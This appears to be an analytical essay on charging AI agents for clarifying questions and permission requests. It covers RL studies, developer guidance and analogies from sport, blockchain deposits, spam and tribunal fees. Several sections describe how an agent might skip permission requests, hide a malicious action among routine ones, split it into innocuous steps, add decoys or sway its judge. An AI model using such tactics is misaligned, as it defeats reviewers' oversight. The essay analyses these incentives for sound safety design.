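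A charge can also vary from one conversation to the next. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the charge in the model's prompt and trained the model on many values of it. The model's reward was its accuracy, out of 100, minus the charge for each question and a smaller charge for each word of the answer. Someone who asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won could mean the men's team or the women's. If asking which team they mean would raise expected accuracy by 40 points, the model should ask when the charge is 20, and guess or give both answers when it is 50.

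Models that were only told the charges in their prompts didn't adjust to them properly, even when told to reason about which action would bring the highest reward. The trained model did adjust, even to charges it hadn't seen in training. A deployer could therefore raise the charge when a reviewer is busy and lower it when the agent is about to do something risky, without retraining the model. The main tests used Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so current models may respond better to charges given only in a prompt.

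### Charging only for poor questions

Other designs reward good questions and penalize bad ones. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) took exam questions, removed details that the answer depends on, such as a patient's age or history of diabetes, and trained a small model to ask for them. A second language model played the user, kept a list of what was missing, and graded each turn.

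| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Training raised the model's accuracy on questions with missing details from 33.2% to 61.5%. The model still rarely kept asking once it had everything it needed, though the rate rose from 0.3% to 3.0%. In a separate test that mixed vague and clear tasks, it asked about 94.1% of the vague ones, up from 64.7%, but it also began asking about clear ones, and the share of those it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. These four rates all fit a test with just 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, so the drop in direct answers may amount to three tasks.

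The reward still makes such a fall likely. Every training question had something missing, and answering early always lost two points, so the model never practised on a question it should have answered at once. Similarly, an agent trained only on dangerous actions would probably learn to ask about everything. Rewarding each good question can also encourage the model to split one question into several. If training adds up the rewards from each turn, asking about two missing details separately earns 1.6, while asking about both together earns 1.0.

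Zhao and colleagues trained another version of the model to correct false claims in users' questions. In 46.3% of cases, it kept asking after it had dealt with every claim, compared with 0.8% before training. The penalty for pointless questions was 0.8 in both versions, so that penalty alone doesn't determine how much a model over-asks.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) did not penalize unnecessary questions. It rewarded a model for putting its question in the required format and for the question's quality, which another language model graded. On travel and restaurant bookings, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. Conversations also shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, because the model asked one specific question early and avoided several exchanges later. This shows that not penalizing questions doesn't have to make conversations long, at least when users' requests are often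 ambiguous. Acikgoz and colleagues warn, though, that without a penalty a model could learn to ask long or repetitive questions to collect more reward.

In software work, an agent can do just as well with fewer questions if they are better. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from bug descriptions, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model, rewarding it for questions that were relevant to the fix and that a user could realistically answer. A user can usually copy out an error message, for example, but won't know the internal state of the program's cache. With this model's questions, the agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs, about as many as with GPT-5's questions, but the user answered an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. They also found that success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly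 because useless answers cluttered the agent's instructions.

### Charging for questions that add no information

A designer can also score a question by how the user's reply changes the chance of a correct answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) does this for questions about financial tables, where a user might ask for a figure without giving the year. A copy of the model with fixed weights estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The agent's question earns a reward if the reply raises that probability, nothing if the reply leaves it unchanged, and a small penalty if the reply lowers it.

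A second part of the reward concerns when to ask. If the query is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the query is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking. Under this part alone, the model should ask whenever its estimated chance of ambiguity is above one third. Li and colleagues removed each part of the reward in turn to see what it contributed.

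| How the model learned | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Reward for the answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| Answer and information | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.74 |
| Answer and when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.74 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.80 |

In the second row, the model lost nothing by asking a well-formed question, and a wrong answer lowered its reward, yet it asked about fewer than one in eleven ambiguous queries. It had started from a version that never asked, so few of its attempts contained a question to learn from. A flat charge for asking would only reinforce the silence of a model like this. The model began to ask when it was rewarded directly for asking at the right time, but to give that reward, the designer needs examples that someone has already labelled as ambiguous or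 clear.

Always asking is no better. The untrained model had an answer score of 0.18 when an instruction made it ask every time, and 0.31 when it was told to answer directly. The fully trained model's 26% also understates how much it over-asked. About 16% of the queries in the dataset are ambiguous, so if the test had the same mix, roughly six in ten of the model's questions were about clear queries.

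The same reward had quite different effects on other models. A version of Gemma 2 that Li and colleagues trained with it asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. Changing the size of the gains and losses for asking had no steady effect either. The original model asked questions on 68.1% of ambiguous queries when the value was 0.1 instead of 0.3, and on 78.9% when it was 0.5, both less than at 0.3. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be chance. Even so, a designer can't choose a charge from the formula and assume the agent will respond as intended.

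The model also asked less when the simulated user gave bad answers. GPT-4o played the user in most of the training. When a much weaker model replaced it, the replacement answered correctly in only one of eight cases that Li and colleagues checked. The trained model then asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous queries. Asking less is sensible when replies are useless, and the result also suggests that an agent trained with careless reviewers could learn not to ask, and would keep that habit with careful ones.

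*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward for customer service agents. A question scores above zero if the user's reply makes the user's true goal look more likely, and below zero if it makes that goal look less likely. Not asking scores zero. The number of questions the model asked fell from 4.2 per task to 1.3, and the success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%, compared with 15.4% when it asked no questions. The differences in success amount to only a few of the 165 test tasks, so the drop in questions is the more reliable result.

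When Deng and colleagues instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, the success rate was 13.2%, lower than with no questions. Evidently, a question can be judged good and still not help. Deng and colleagues also made the simulated user answer only specific questions, because a user who volunteers everything would reward vague ones.

Imitation seems to be a poor way to teach agents when not to ask. *AgentAsk* (2025), which trains AI agents to question one another, moves from imitation to rewards because a model can't learn this by copying logged examples.

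### When the agent could act without permission

In the experiments on clarifying questions, the agent could raise its own score by asking a good question. A permission request can lower it, because the reviewer may refuse. If the agent is able to act without permission, its decision to ask depends on what happens when it doesn't. Asking pays only if

c + f × L < d × P

where c is the charge, f is the chance of refusal, L is what the agent loses if the reviewer refuses, d is the chance that someone detects an unapproved action, and P is the penalty for it.

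Suppose an agent is charged 2 points for asking permission and has a 20% chance of being refused, which loses it another 10 points. Asking then loses it 4 points on average. If acting without permission is detected 5% of the time, the penalty must exceed 80 points to make asking worthwhile. Without the charge, it would only have to exceed 40. At this detection rate, each extra point of charge requires another 20 points of penalty.

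The condition is hardest to meet for the requests that reviewers most need to see. If an action is so dangerous that the reviewer would refuse it 90% of the time, asking costs the agent 11 on average and the penalty must exceed 220. With a penalty of 100, the agent would ask about mostly harmless actions and take dangerous ones without asking, so its approval rate would be misleadingly high. If the developer's checks caught half of all unapproved actions, the penalty would need to exceed only 8 for the mostly harmless action and 22 for the dangerous one.

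Raising the penalty may not work in training. GRPO, as Li and colleagues describe it, subtracts the group's average from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent is caught in one of five attempts and the other four score about the same as each other. The attempt where it was caught then scores −2 whether the penalty was 80 or 8,000. In most groups the agent is never caught, and the attempts that skipped the request score higher than those that asked. The agent could therefore learn to skip requests even though the penalty satisfies the condition in theory.

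The Oversight Game avoids this problem by assuming that a penalty follows every violation. In the lock task, the expected penalty at the first risky step is 32 points. If training detected only 5% of violations, the expected penalty would be 1.6 points, less than the agent's own charge of 3 for asking.

An approval gate stops the agent from acting without permission, so the agent has to choose between asking and giving up. With the same numbers, asking is worth 6 on average (80% of 10, minus the charge of 2) and giving up is worth nothing, so the agent asks even without penalties or detection. A charge above 8 would make it give up, which wastes the work but doesn't let an unapproved action through. Overman and Bayati leave gates out of their model because they want to study what makes an agent defer when nobody can force it to.

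But a gate stops only the actions its rules cover. If a command that no rule covers would do the same job, the condition above applies to that command, and a charge on the gated request makes that command more attractive by the full amount of the charge. This is another reason to exempt mandatory requests from the charge, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### What developers tell their models

Where no gate applies, an agent's requests for permission depend on the judgement its developer trained into it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents about what that judgement should be.

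In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid these delays, such as asking a question and working while it waits for the answer, or making its choices easy to see and reverse. It also wants Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If a missing permission or a confirmation step blocks a task, Claude should be wary of any reasoning that concludes the safeguard doesn't apply. Anthropic would much rather Claude report that it can't finish the task than bypass the safeguard.

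In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these rules, an agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, and the points at which it must check back before continuing. When instructions are unclear, OpenAI wants the model to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against the downsides of asking.

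Both companies ask their models to make roughly the comparison in the asking rule, but in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's advice to keep working while a question is open reduces the time lost to each request, which a charge can't do. OpenAI's agreed checkpoints make some discretionary requests mandatory, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether they are worthwhile. Adding a deduction for every request to the same training would work against these instructions. The conflict would be greatest before the destructive actions where Anthropic wants Claude to pause, because a reviewer is most likely to refuse requests to take them.

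## What changes if the charge is refunded?

If the designer sometimes refunds the charge for asking, the agent's average loss depends on how the request is likely to turn out. The designer could refund the charge when the reviewer approves the action, when the reviewer refuses or changes it, or when someone later judges that the request was worth making. Overman and Bayati chose not to refund it. In their game, the charge represents the effort of being asked, which is the same whether the person then trusts the agent or steps in.

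### Four rules with a charge of two

Suppose the charge is 2 points, a routine request has a 97% chance of approval (the average in Claude Code), and a doubtful one has a 50% chance. If the designer refunds the charge on approval, the agent loses it only when the reviewer refuses. The average loss is then 3% × 2 = 0.06 points for the routine request and 50% × 2 = 1 point for the doubtful one. The table adds a dangerous request that the reviewer would approve 10% of the time.

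| Rule | Routine request | Doubtful request | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refund on approval | 0.06 | 1 | 1.80 |
| Refund on refusal or change | 1.94 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Refund if judged worthwhile | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The last row covers the case where the judge finds 5% of routine requests, 80% of doubtful ones and 90% of dangerous ones worthwhile. All the figures are based on the assumptions that the agent knows these chances, that it cares only about its average score, and that the designer returns either the whole charge or none of it. An approval with changes counts as a refusal.

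Refunding the charge when a request is approved leaves almost no charge for routine requests and discourages the ones that most need review. An agent trained this way would tend to ask about every file edit but not about deletions, and it would still have a high approval rate.

Refunding the charge only when the reviewer refuses or changes the request has the opposite effect, but it is unfair to some good requests. Suppose the reviewer spends ten minutes checking the directory of old build files, finds nothing anyone needs, and approves the deletion. The agent was right to ask but still loses 2 points. A judge could refund the charge here, as long as the judge considers what the agent knew when it asked and not what the reviewer later found.

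The reviewer spends time on a request whether or not the charge is refunded, unless the agent withdraws the request before anyone reads it. If an agent fully shared the user's interests, a flat charge equal to the value of that time would lead it to ask exactly when asking was worthwhile, and a refund would make it ask too often. The argument for refunding the charge when permission is refused is that many agents' scores leave out the harm a refusal prevents, and the refund partly makes up for that omission.

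How well the refusal rule works depends on the reviewer, whose decision may have little to do with whether the action was dangerous. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like them, an agent that asked about a dangerous command would lose 1.73 points on average, almost as much as for a routine request.

### The agent still loses by a refusal

An agent that can act without permission compares what it could lose by asking with the risk that someone detects an unapproved action. In the earlier example, the agent lost 10 points when it was refused, and someone detected 5% of unapproved actions. Refunds change how large the penalty for an unapproved action must be to make asking the better choice.

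| Rule | Penalty needed if the reviewer refuses 20% of the time | Penalty needed if the reviewer refuses 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 40 | 180 |
| Refund on refusal or change | 72 | 184 |
| Refund on approval | 48 | 216 |
| No refund | 80 | 220 |

For the dangerous action, refunding the charge on refusal removes nearly all the reluctance to ask that the charge adds. But the agent is already very reluctant to ask without any charge, because it loses its 10 points when the reviewer says no. Detecting 10% of unapproved actions instead of 5% would halve every figure in the table. For the dangerous action, that would help far more than any change to the refund.

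### How an agent could exploit each rule

An agent trained to maximise its score may get refunds in ways the designer didn't intend. The next table shows the average charge for some of these ways, assuming that the reviewer judges each action independently and approves a combined request unchanged only if every part is acceptable.

| What the agent does | No refund | Refund on approval | Refund on refusal or change |
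|---|---|---|---|
| Sends 50 routine requests as padding | 100 | 3 | 97 |
| Proposes something the reviewer is certain to refuse | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Asks about ten routine actions separately | 20 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Asks about the same ten in one request | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Asks about one doubtful action | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Splits it into five steps that look routine | 10 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

An agent can hide a malicious action among harmless ones with little penalty only if the designer refunds the charge for approved requests. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action had a 40% chance of getting past a tiring reviewer when the agent padded it with 50 harmless ones. The agent would lose 3 points on those 50 actions with the refund and about 100 under a flat charge.

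Splitting is also most attractive under the approval rule. If each of the five steps has a 97% chance of approval, all five are approved 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the whole action. The average charge falls from 1 point to 0.3. Hossain and colleagues call the result a cumulative authorization failure, in which steps that are each acceptable add up to something the user has forbidden. A reviewer who sees one step at a time can't detect it.

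When the charge is flat or is refunded when the request is refused, the agent loses fewer points by bundling several actions into one request. Ten routine actions lose it 2 points or less if bundled, instead of about 20 if requested separately. Bundling may save the reviewer some time, but it could also hide the one action that matters. Charging for each action instead of each message would remove the incentive to bundle, and charging for the effort of reading the request, as Zhang and colleagues do for questions, would reduce it.

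An agent could get its charge refunded by attaching a decoy to an action it wants. Suppose an agent that wants to delete the old build files asks to delete those and the project's entire history. The reviewer strikes out the history and allows the rest, so the agent gets the deletion it wanted and its charge back. The reviewer may also feel they have done their job by removing the obviously bad part. Proposing the decoy alone seems pointless, since the agent would only get its own charge back. A designer could return only part of the charge when the reviewer changes a request. The designer could also return none if the agent had no plausible reason to propose the removed part, but someone would have to judge whether it did.

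The agent has a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer under every rule, because it loses 10 points when its request is refused. Raising the chance of approval by one percentage point is worth 0.10 points to the agent under a flat charge, 0.12 if the designer refunds the charge on approval, and 0.08 if the designer refunds it on refusal. These differences are small, so the sensible fix is to stop the agent from choosing its reviewer.

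A judge who decides afterwards whether to refund the charge can deal with padding, decoys and splitting only by noticing them. The agent also has a reason to persuade the judge, and might exaggerate the risk of a routine action to make its request look conscientious. The judge could rely less on the agent's account by reading a record that the agent can't edit. Hossain and colleagues' approval system keeps such a record of the tools the agent used and the source of each file's contents.

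The agent also shouldn't judge its own requests. Li and colleagues rewarded questions by how much the user's reply helped, normally as scored by a frozen copy of the model. When they let the model in training score itself, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous queries instead of 87%, and its answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.61. They attribute this to the scores shifting as the model changed, which left it no stable standard to learn from. The model doesn't seem to have been giving itself inflated scores, since its average reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53 during training.

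### Refunds larger than the charge

If a refund only cancels the charge, the agent can never make a profit just by asking. The best it can do is break even. A larger refund removes this limit. With a charge c, a refund R and a chance p of getting the refund, a request earns

p × R − c

on average. When R equals c, this is never above zero. With a charge of 2 and a refund of 3 on approval, each routine request earns 0.91 points, so an agent could earn 91 points by asking a hundred times for permission to do things nobody would object to. With the same refund on refusal, it could earn 100 points by proposing a hundred times to wipe the user's home directory.

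Something similar happened to the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project paid people who reported security flaws and charged nothing for wrong reports. AI tools then made reports very easy to write. In a May 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduces, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote, "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time". TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes him saying that seven reports arrived within sixteen hours and none identified a vulnerability. In early 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

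A refund that only cancels the charge doesn't give a silent agent any reason to speak, because it only makes asking neutral for the agent instead of slightly bad. This is probably why experiments that train models to ask clarifying questions often refund more than the charge. Li and colleagues' reward for knowing when to ask, for example, amounts to a charge of 0.3 with a refund of 0.6 if the query is ambiguous, plus a penalty for staying silent about an ambiguous one. Their model asked far more often when it should have, but it also asked more unnecessary questions.

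Zhao and colleagues also rewarded useful questions. In their small test of vague and clear tasks, the model they had trained to correct users' false claims asked about every vague task and about half of the clear ones. The original model asked about none of the clear ones.

A bonus for good requests is less risky in training than in use. In Li and colleagues' training data, each query was already labelled as ambiguous or clear, so the model couldn't earn points by creating ambiguity. An agent in use writes its own proposals, so if it gets a bonus for refusals, it can write proposals that deserve to be refused. A designer might therefore reward good requests on prepared training tasks, but on real work only refund the charge or not impose one.

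No published experiment appears to have tested a refunded charge on permission requests. Zhang and colleagues tested fixed budgets for questions, without refunds. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses the closest accounting. It studies when a language model's decisions about moderating online content should go to a person for review. It treats the cost of human review as wasted if the model was right, and as offset by the harm avoided if the model was wrong. This resembles refunding a charge when the review changes the decision, but the formula evaluates a separate program that chooses which cases to send for review. The moderating model isn't charged for reviews, so the study can't show whether an agent would learn to exploit the refund.

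### Challenges in sport

Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced a refunded charge in 2026. The umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike, and the pitcher, catcher or batter can challenge the call by tapping their hat or helmet. A twelve-camera system then decides whether the pitch was a ball or a strike. Under MLB's published rules, each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps every one that succeeds. The process takes about 15 seconds. MLB's *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* says players have roughly two seconds to decide whether to challenge, and warns them not to waste a challenge when little is at stake.

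Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 per game, of which 5,686 succeeded. About two challenges failed per game, one for each team. The average team finished with roughly half of its allowance unused, so players were holding back.

The refund changes when a challenge is worth making. Let G be what the team gains if the call changes, V what an unspent challenge would be worth later in the game, and p the chance that the player is right. The player should challenge when

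p × G > (1 − p) × V

If G and V are equal, the player should challenge whenever they are more than 50% sure. Without the refund, the team would lose V even when the player was right, so a call of that importance would never be worth challenging. With the refund, the more often a player is right, the less the team loses per challenge on average.

A refundable charge can't improve players' judgement, though. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. One catcher, J.T. Realmuto, won 81%. Over the season, challenges gained the Cincinnati Reds an estimated 16.8 runs and lost Cleveland 13.4. An overconfident agent would presumably do as badly as an overconfident pitcher, even without the two-second limit.

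According to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026), teams made more challenges in the playoffs, and batters' challenges succeeded more often. Higher stakes don't fully explain this, because a saved challenge is also worth more in a playoff game. Players may have improved with practice.

Tennis and cricket have used the same principle, letting players keep a challenge that succeeds. Cricket teams also keep a failed review if ball tracking shows that the umpire's decision was too close to overturn. This is like refunding the charge for a doubtful request that the reviewer ends up approving.

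The baseball rule refunds a challenge that changes a decision, so for an agent it corresponds to a refund when the reviewer refuses or changes the plan, not when the reviewer approves it. If an agent had two requests and lost one each time the reviewer approved its plan unchanged, it would run out after about two routine requests and have none left for a dangerous action. With a refund on approval, two requests would last for about 67 routine ones. The baseball rule would therefore suit an agent only if software had already handled the routine actions.

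Players and agents also want different things. A player challenges someone else's decision and wants it changed, so the refund comes with the result the player wanted. An agent proposes its own action and usually wants the reviewer to approve it unchanged, so if refusals are refunded, it gets its charge back when it doesn't get what it asked for. Baseball players also can't create a wrong call in order to challenge it, and the cameras used to review calls are much more reliable than a person clicking through prompts.

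One baseball rule is worth copying. If a game goes into extra innings and a team has no challenges left, it gets one for each extra inning, according to ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026). Unused ones don't accumulate. An agent with a limited budget could similarly have one request in reserve for late in a long task, when it might otherwise have to guess or give up.

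### Deposits on proposals

The Cosmos Hub is a blockchain, a shared ledger whose users hold a digital token called ATOM and vote on how to run the system. Anyone can put a proposal to the vote by depositing a minimum amount of ATOM. *Increase Deposit Amount for Cosmos Hub Governance* describes a rule that refunds the deposit whether voters accept or reject the proposal, unless enough voters veto it. Cosmos's documentation adds that depositors also lose their money if the proposal never collects the minimum. Once a proposal reaches a vote, the refund therefore depends on whether voters regard it as legitimate, not on whether it passes.

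The deposit has grown, mainly to keep out spam. Valopers' *Proposals of #87* records the plan to raise it from 64 ATOM (then about $640) to 250 ATOM (about $2,500). The higher deposit took effect around 2022, but it didn't stop the spam. In early 2024, Govmos's *Raise the Governance MinDeposit to 500 ATOMs* counted 16 vetoed spam proposals among the latest 50. By that November, there had been 49 such proposals since the start of the year, and the spammers had lost more than 12,000 ATOM, according to Citadel One's *Increase Deposit Amount for Cosmos Hub governance to 500 $ATOM*.

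The spammers kept paying because they wanted people to see the proposal, not to vote for it. *Governance Proposal Spam* (Tremback, 2023) explains that popular websites listed every proposal with a full deposit, so spammers could use the list to show malicious links to many people. Tremback opposed a higher deposit because nobody knew how high it would have to be, and proposed that websites hide proposals with an overwhelming share of vetoes. One site that did this was soon free of spam. A charge on permission requests would have the same weakness if an agent, or someone controlling it, gained more from the reviewer's attention than the charge took away.

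Voters nevertheless doubled the deposit to 500 ATOM, with 92.62% in favour (Valopers, *Increase Deposit Amount for Cosmos Hub governance to 500 $ATOM*, 2024). ATOM had fallen to $4.20, so the new deposit was worth about $2,100, less than the old deposit was worth when voters set it. Nobody seems to have published a count of spam since then. According to Cosmos, the Hub now also requires a minimum initial deposit, so even a clear fall in spam could have more than one cause.

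A refundable deposit can also keep out people with good proposals, because they have to find the money first. In the discussion that Govmos started, one of the network's smaller operators said they had deposited all of their ATOM and still needed help from friends to reach 250. Similarly, an agent that uses the last request in its budget can't ask anything else until the reviewer answers, even if it is sure of getting the request back.

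Cardano, another blockchain, requires a much larger deposit that is easier to get back. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) puts it at 100,000 of the network's ADA tokens, about $16,000 in July 2026. It argues that the deposit prevents spam by making frivolous proposals cost money, but proposers get the deposit back even if their proposal expires without enough support. At 5% annual interest, tying up $16,000 for a month costs about $67. The deposit may therefore do more to exclude people who don't have $16,000 than to deter bad proposals.

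### Deposits on bug reports

Companies that pay for reports of security flaws have begun to ask for deposits too. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a platform where a company can require researchers to hold a deposit, for example $100, before they send a report. Researchers keep the deposit if the report is valid, or wrong but legitimate, and lose it for spam, low-effort AI-generated reports, or deliberately exaggerating how serious a flaw is. Cantina gives no figures on reports before and after the change, so it isn't clear how well the deposits work.

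A deposit could deter careless reports. Suppose a report takes no effort to write and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000. Sending it earns $10 on average. If the sender also loses a $100 deposit whenever the report is wrong, sending it loses $89 on average. But if the judge returns the deposit for honest mistakes and can't tell them from careless ones, most of this deterrent disappears.

Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* recommends generous refunds for anyone who is at all earnest. If that led to too many arguments about who was earnest, Cohen would replace the deposit with a fee that the company could return at its own discretion. Cohen also admits that dishonest companies could advertise rewards, reject every report and keep the deposits. One reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, so that whoever judges the reports would gain nothing by being harsh.

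When an agent forfeits points, nobody else receives them, so that conflict of interest disappears. But a reviewer who also judges whether the request was worthwhile still has a reason to be harsh, because marking it as a waste of time teaches the agent to interrupt less. That is pleasant for the reviewer even when the agent was right to ask.

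## Do fees keep out worthless requests or worthwhile ones?

Governments have imposed fees and other burdens on people seeking a tribunal hearing, a doctor or a welfare payment. These usually reduced the number of requests, but they often removed good requests along with bad ones. Designers may hope that a charge for asking would improve an AI agent's requests, since an agent that gives something up to ask presumably has a reason to. Economists have studied this idea since the 1970s.

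### Why free messages can carry little information

Suppose an agent rates an action's risk from 0 to 100 for a reviewer, who uses the rating to decide how closely to look. If both want the same amount of scrutiny, the agent can give its honest estimate and the reviewer can believe it. Now suppose the agent always wants 10 points less scrutiny than the risk warrants. If the reviewer believed its ratings, the agent would report 60 when the risk was 70. The reviewer would learn to add 10, the agent would start subtracting 20, and soon the reviewer could learn nothing from the exact rating.

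*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, under standard assumptions, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In the usual textbook version, every risk level is equally likely, and each side loses the square of the difference between the scrutiny given and the scrutiny it wanted. On a 100-point scale, an agent that wants 10 points less scrutiny than the reviewer can credibly send at most two messages, "below 70" and "above 70". The reviewer responds with a scrutiny of 35 or 85, the middle of each range. When the risk is exactly 70, the agent wants a scrutiny of 60, which is halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other.

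If the difference were only one point, there could be up to seven ranges. At 25 points or more, no message would carry any information. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), full honesty is possible when the sender and receiver have the same interests, but the receiver might as well ignore the sender when their interests are exactly opposed.

The agent can't misstate the command in a permission request, because that command is what will run if the reviewer approves. But it can misstate the command's purpose or risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats unverifiable talk and verifiable evidence as two ends of a continuum, and a permission request falls between them. The agent's honesty matters less when the reviewer can verify more of the request. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, for example, volunteers caught more malicious requests when they could see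 a log of the agent's earlier steps.

### When a cost makes a message believable

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an expensive signal can be informative even if it has no other use. Suppose a degree teaches nothing, yet raises a worker's lifetime pay by $100,000 because employers take it as a sign of ability. If the fees and effort of getting it amount to $60,000 for able workers and $150,000 for less able ones, only the able workers will get it, and employers will be right to treat it as a sign of ability. If they amount to $60,000 for everyone, everyone will get it and employers will learn nothing from it.

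A flat fee is the same for every sender, so whether it deters a sender depends only on how much that sender gains from being heard. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) applied this reasoning to ordeals, which are burdens such as queues and long forms that people must go through to get a benefit. In an example that Herlitz quotes, one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a welfare payment and another would gain 10. An ordeal that reduces well-being by 11 units leaves the first person 89 units better off and deters the second from applying.

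The 11 units are wasted, which is the main objection to ordeals such as queues. Deducting points from an agent's score doesn't cause this kind of waste, so a designer can use deductions more freely than a government can use queues.

The example works because the person who gains more is also the person the government wants to help. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected waiting and travelling to deter richer people especially, since their time is worth more. But the appendix to Deshpande and Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* shows that the same model gives the opposite result if the burden is harder on less able people, as a complicated form may be.

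### Charging for email

Sending one more email costs almost nothing, so spam is profitable even if hardly anyone responds (Brynjolfsson, 2007). In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed to deter spam by making the sender's computer spend time solving a puzzle for each message. The recipient's computer could check the solution almost instantly. If each puzzle took ten seconds, one computer could send 8,640 messages a day, which is plenty for a person but far too few for a spammer.

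But spammers who send from hijacked computers don't pay for the computing. With 10,000 such machines, a spammer could still send 86 million messages a day. A legitimate newsletter with a million subscribers would need 116 computers running all day to send one issue.

Postage in money would be harder to avoid, but Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) argue in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* that a tax on messages can block valuable ones and let harmful ones through. Suppose postage is one cent. A stranger who notices a mistake on someone's website might not bother to pay even that, although the owner would have paid a dollar to know. An advertiser who earns two cents per message will pay the cent and waste ten cents' worth of each recipient's time. The postage is the same whatever the message is worth to the sender or the recipient, and senders compare it only with their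 own gain.

Loder and colleagues propose an "attention bond" instead. The recipient sets an amount that a sender must put at risk to deliver a first message, and keeps the money if the message is unwelcome. Otherwise the sender gets it back. Because the refund depends on what the message was worth to its reader, senders who know that their messages are unwelcome expect to pay more than those who don't. With a bond of 50 cents, a former colleague who is 98% likely to be welcome loses one cent on average, while a spammer who is 1% likely to be welcome loses 49.5 cents.

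*Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) shows that a bond can sometimes leave recipients better off than a free filter that never makes mistakes. Suppose an advertiser would gain $1 by reaching someone who would lose 20 cents' worth of time on the message. A perfect filter would block it. With a 50-cent bond, the advertiser would send the message even though it expects the recipient to keep the money. The recipient would come out 30 cents ahead and the advertiser 50 cents ahead.

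Neither idea became normal for email. Brynjolfsson recalls Bill Gates predicting in January 2004 that spam would be solved within two years, and puts spam at roughly 90% of email in September 2007. *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam* (Joseph and Thevaranjan, 2008) describes services that charged legitimate marketers postage, and a less well-known alternative in which marketers posted bonds. Extending bonds to everyone would have required a payment system covering every sender, which would have been expensive to build and an obvious target for fraud. People also had little reason to join before most of their correspondents did. A filter works without anyone else's cooperation, which is probably a large part of why people adopted filters instead.

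Developers who deduct points from their own agents for asking permission don't have this problem, because they control the agents' training and software. But lost points don't compensate the reviewer as a forfeited bond would, so an agent willing to lose points can take up the reviewer's attention and give nothing in return.

### Employment tribunals in Britain

From July 2013 to July 2017, workers in Britain had to pay to take an employer to an employment tribunal, which had previously been free. A simple claim cost £390 if it went to a hearing, and a more complex one, such as unfair dismissal, cost £1,200. The government mainly wanted users to pay more of the tribunals' costs, but also to deter weak and vexatious claims. Its forecasts assumed that every £100 of fee would reduce claims by 1% to 5%, so simple claims would fall by 20% at most.

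The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) puts the lasting fall in tribunal claims at 66–70%, with simple claims falling further than complex ones. Because claims fell much further than forecast, fees, after remissions for people who couldn't afford to pay, covered 13% of the tribunals' costs instead of the third the government had expected.

The remaining claims were no stronger. A lower share of claims succeeded after the fees came in than before, and the government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. (This comparison isn't perfect. Some employers reportedly put off settling to see whether the worker would pay, which could have changed the mix of cases that reached a decision.)

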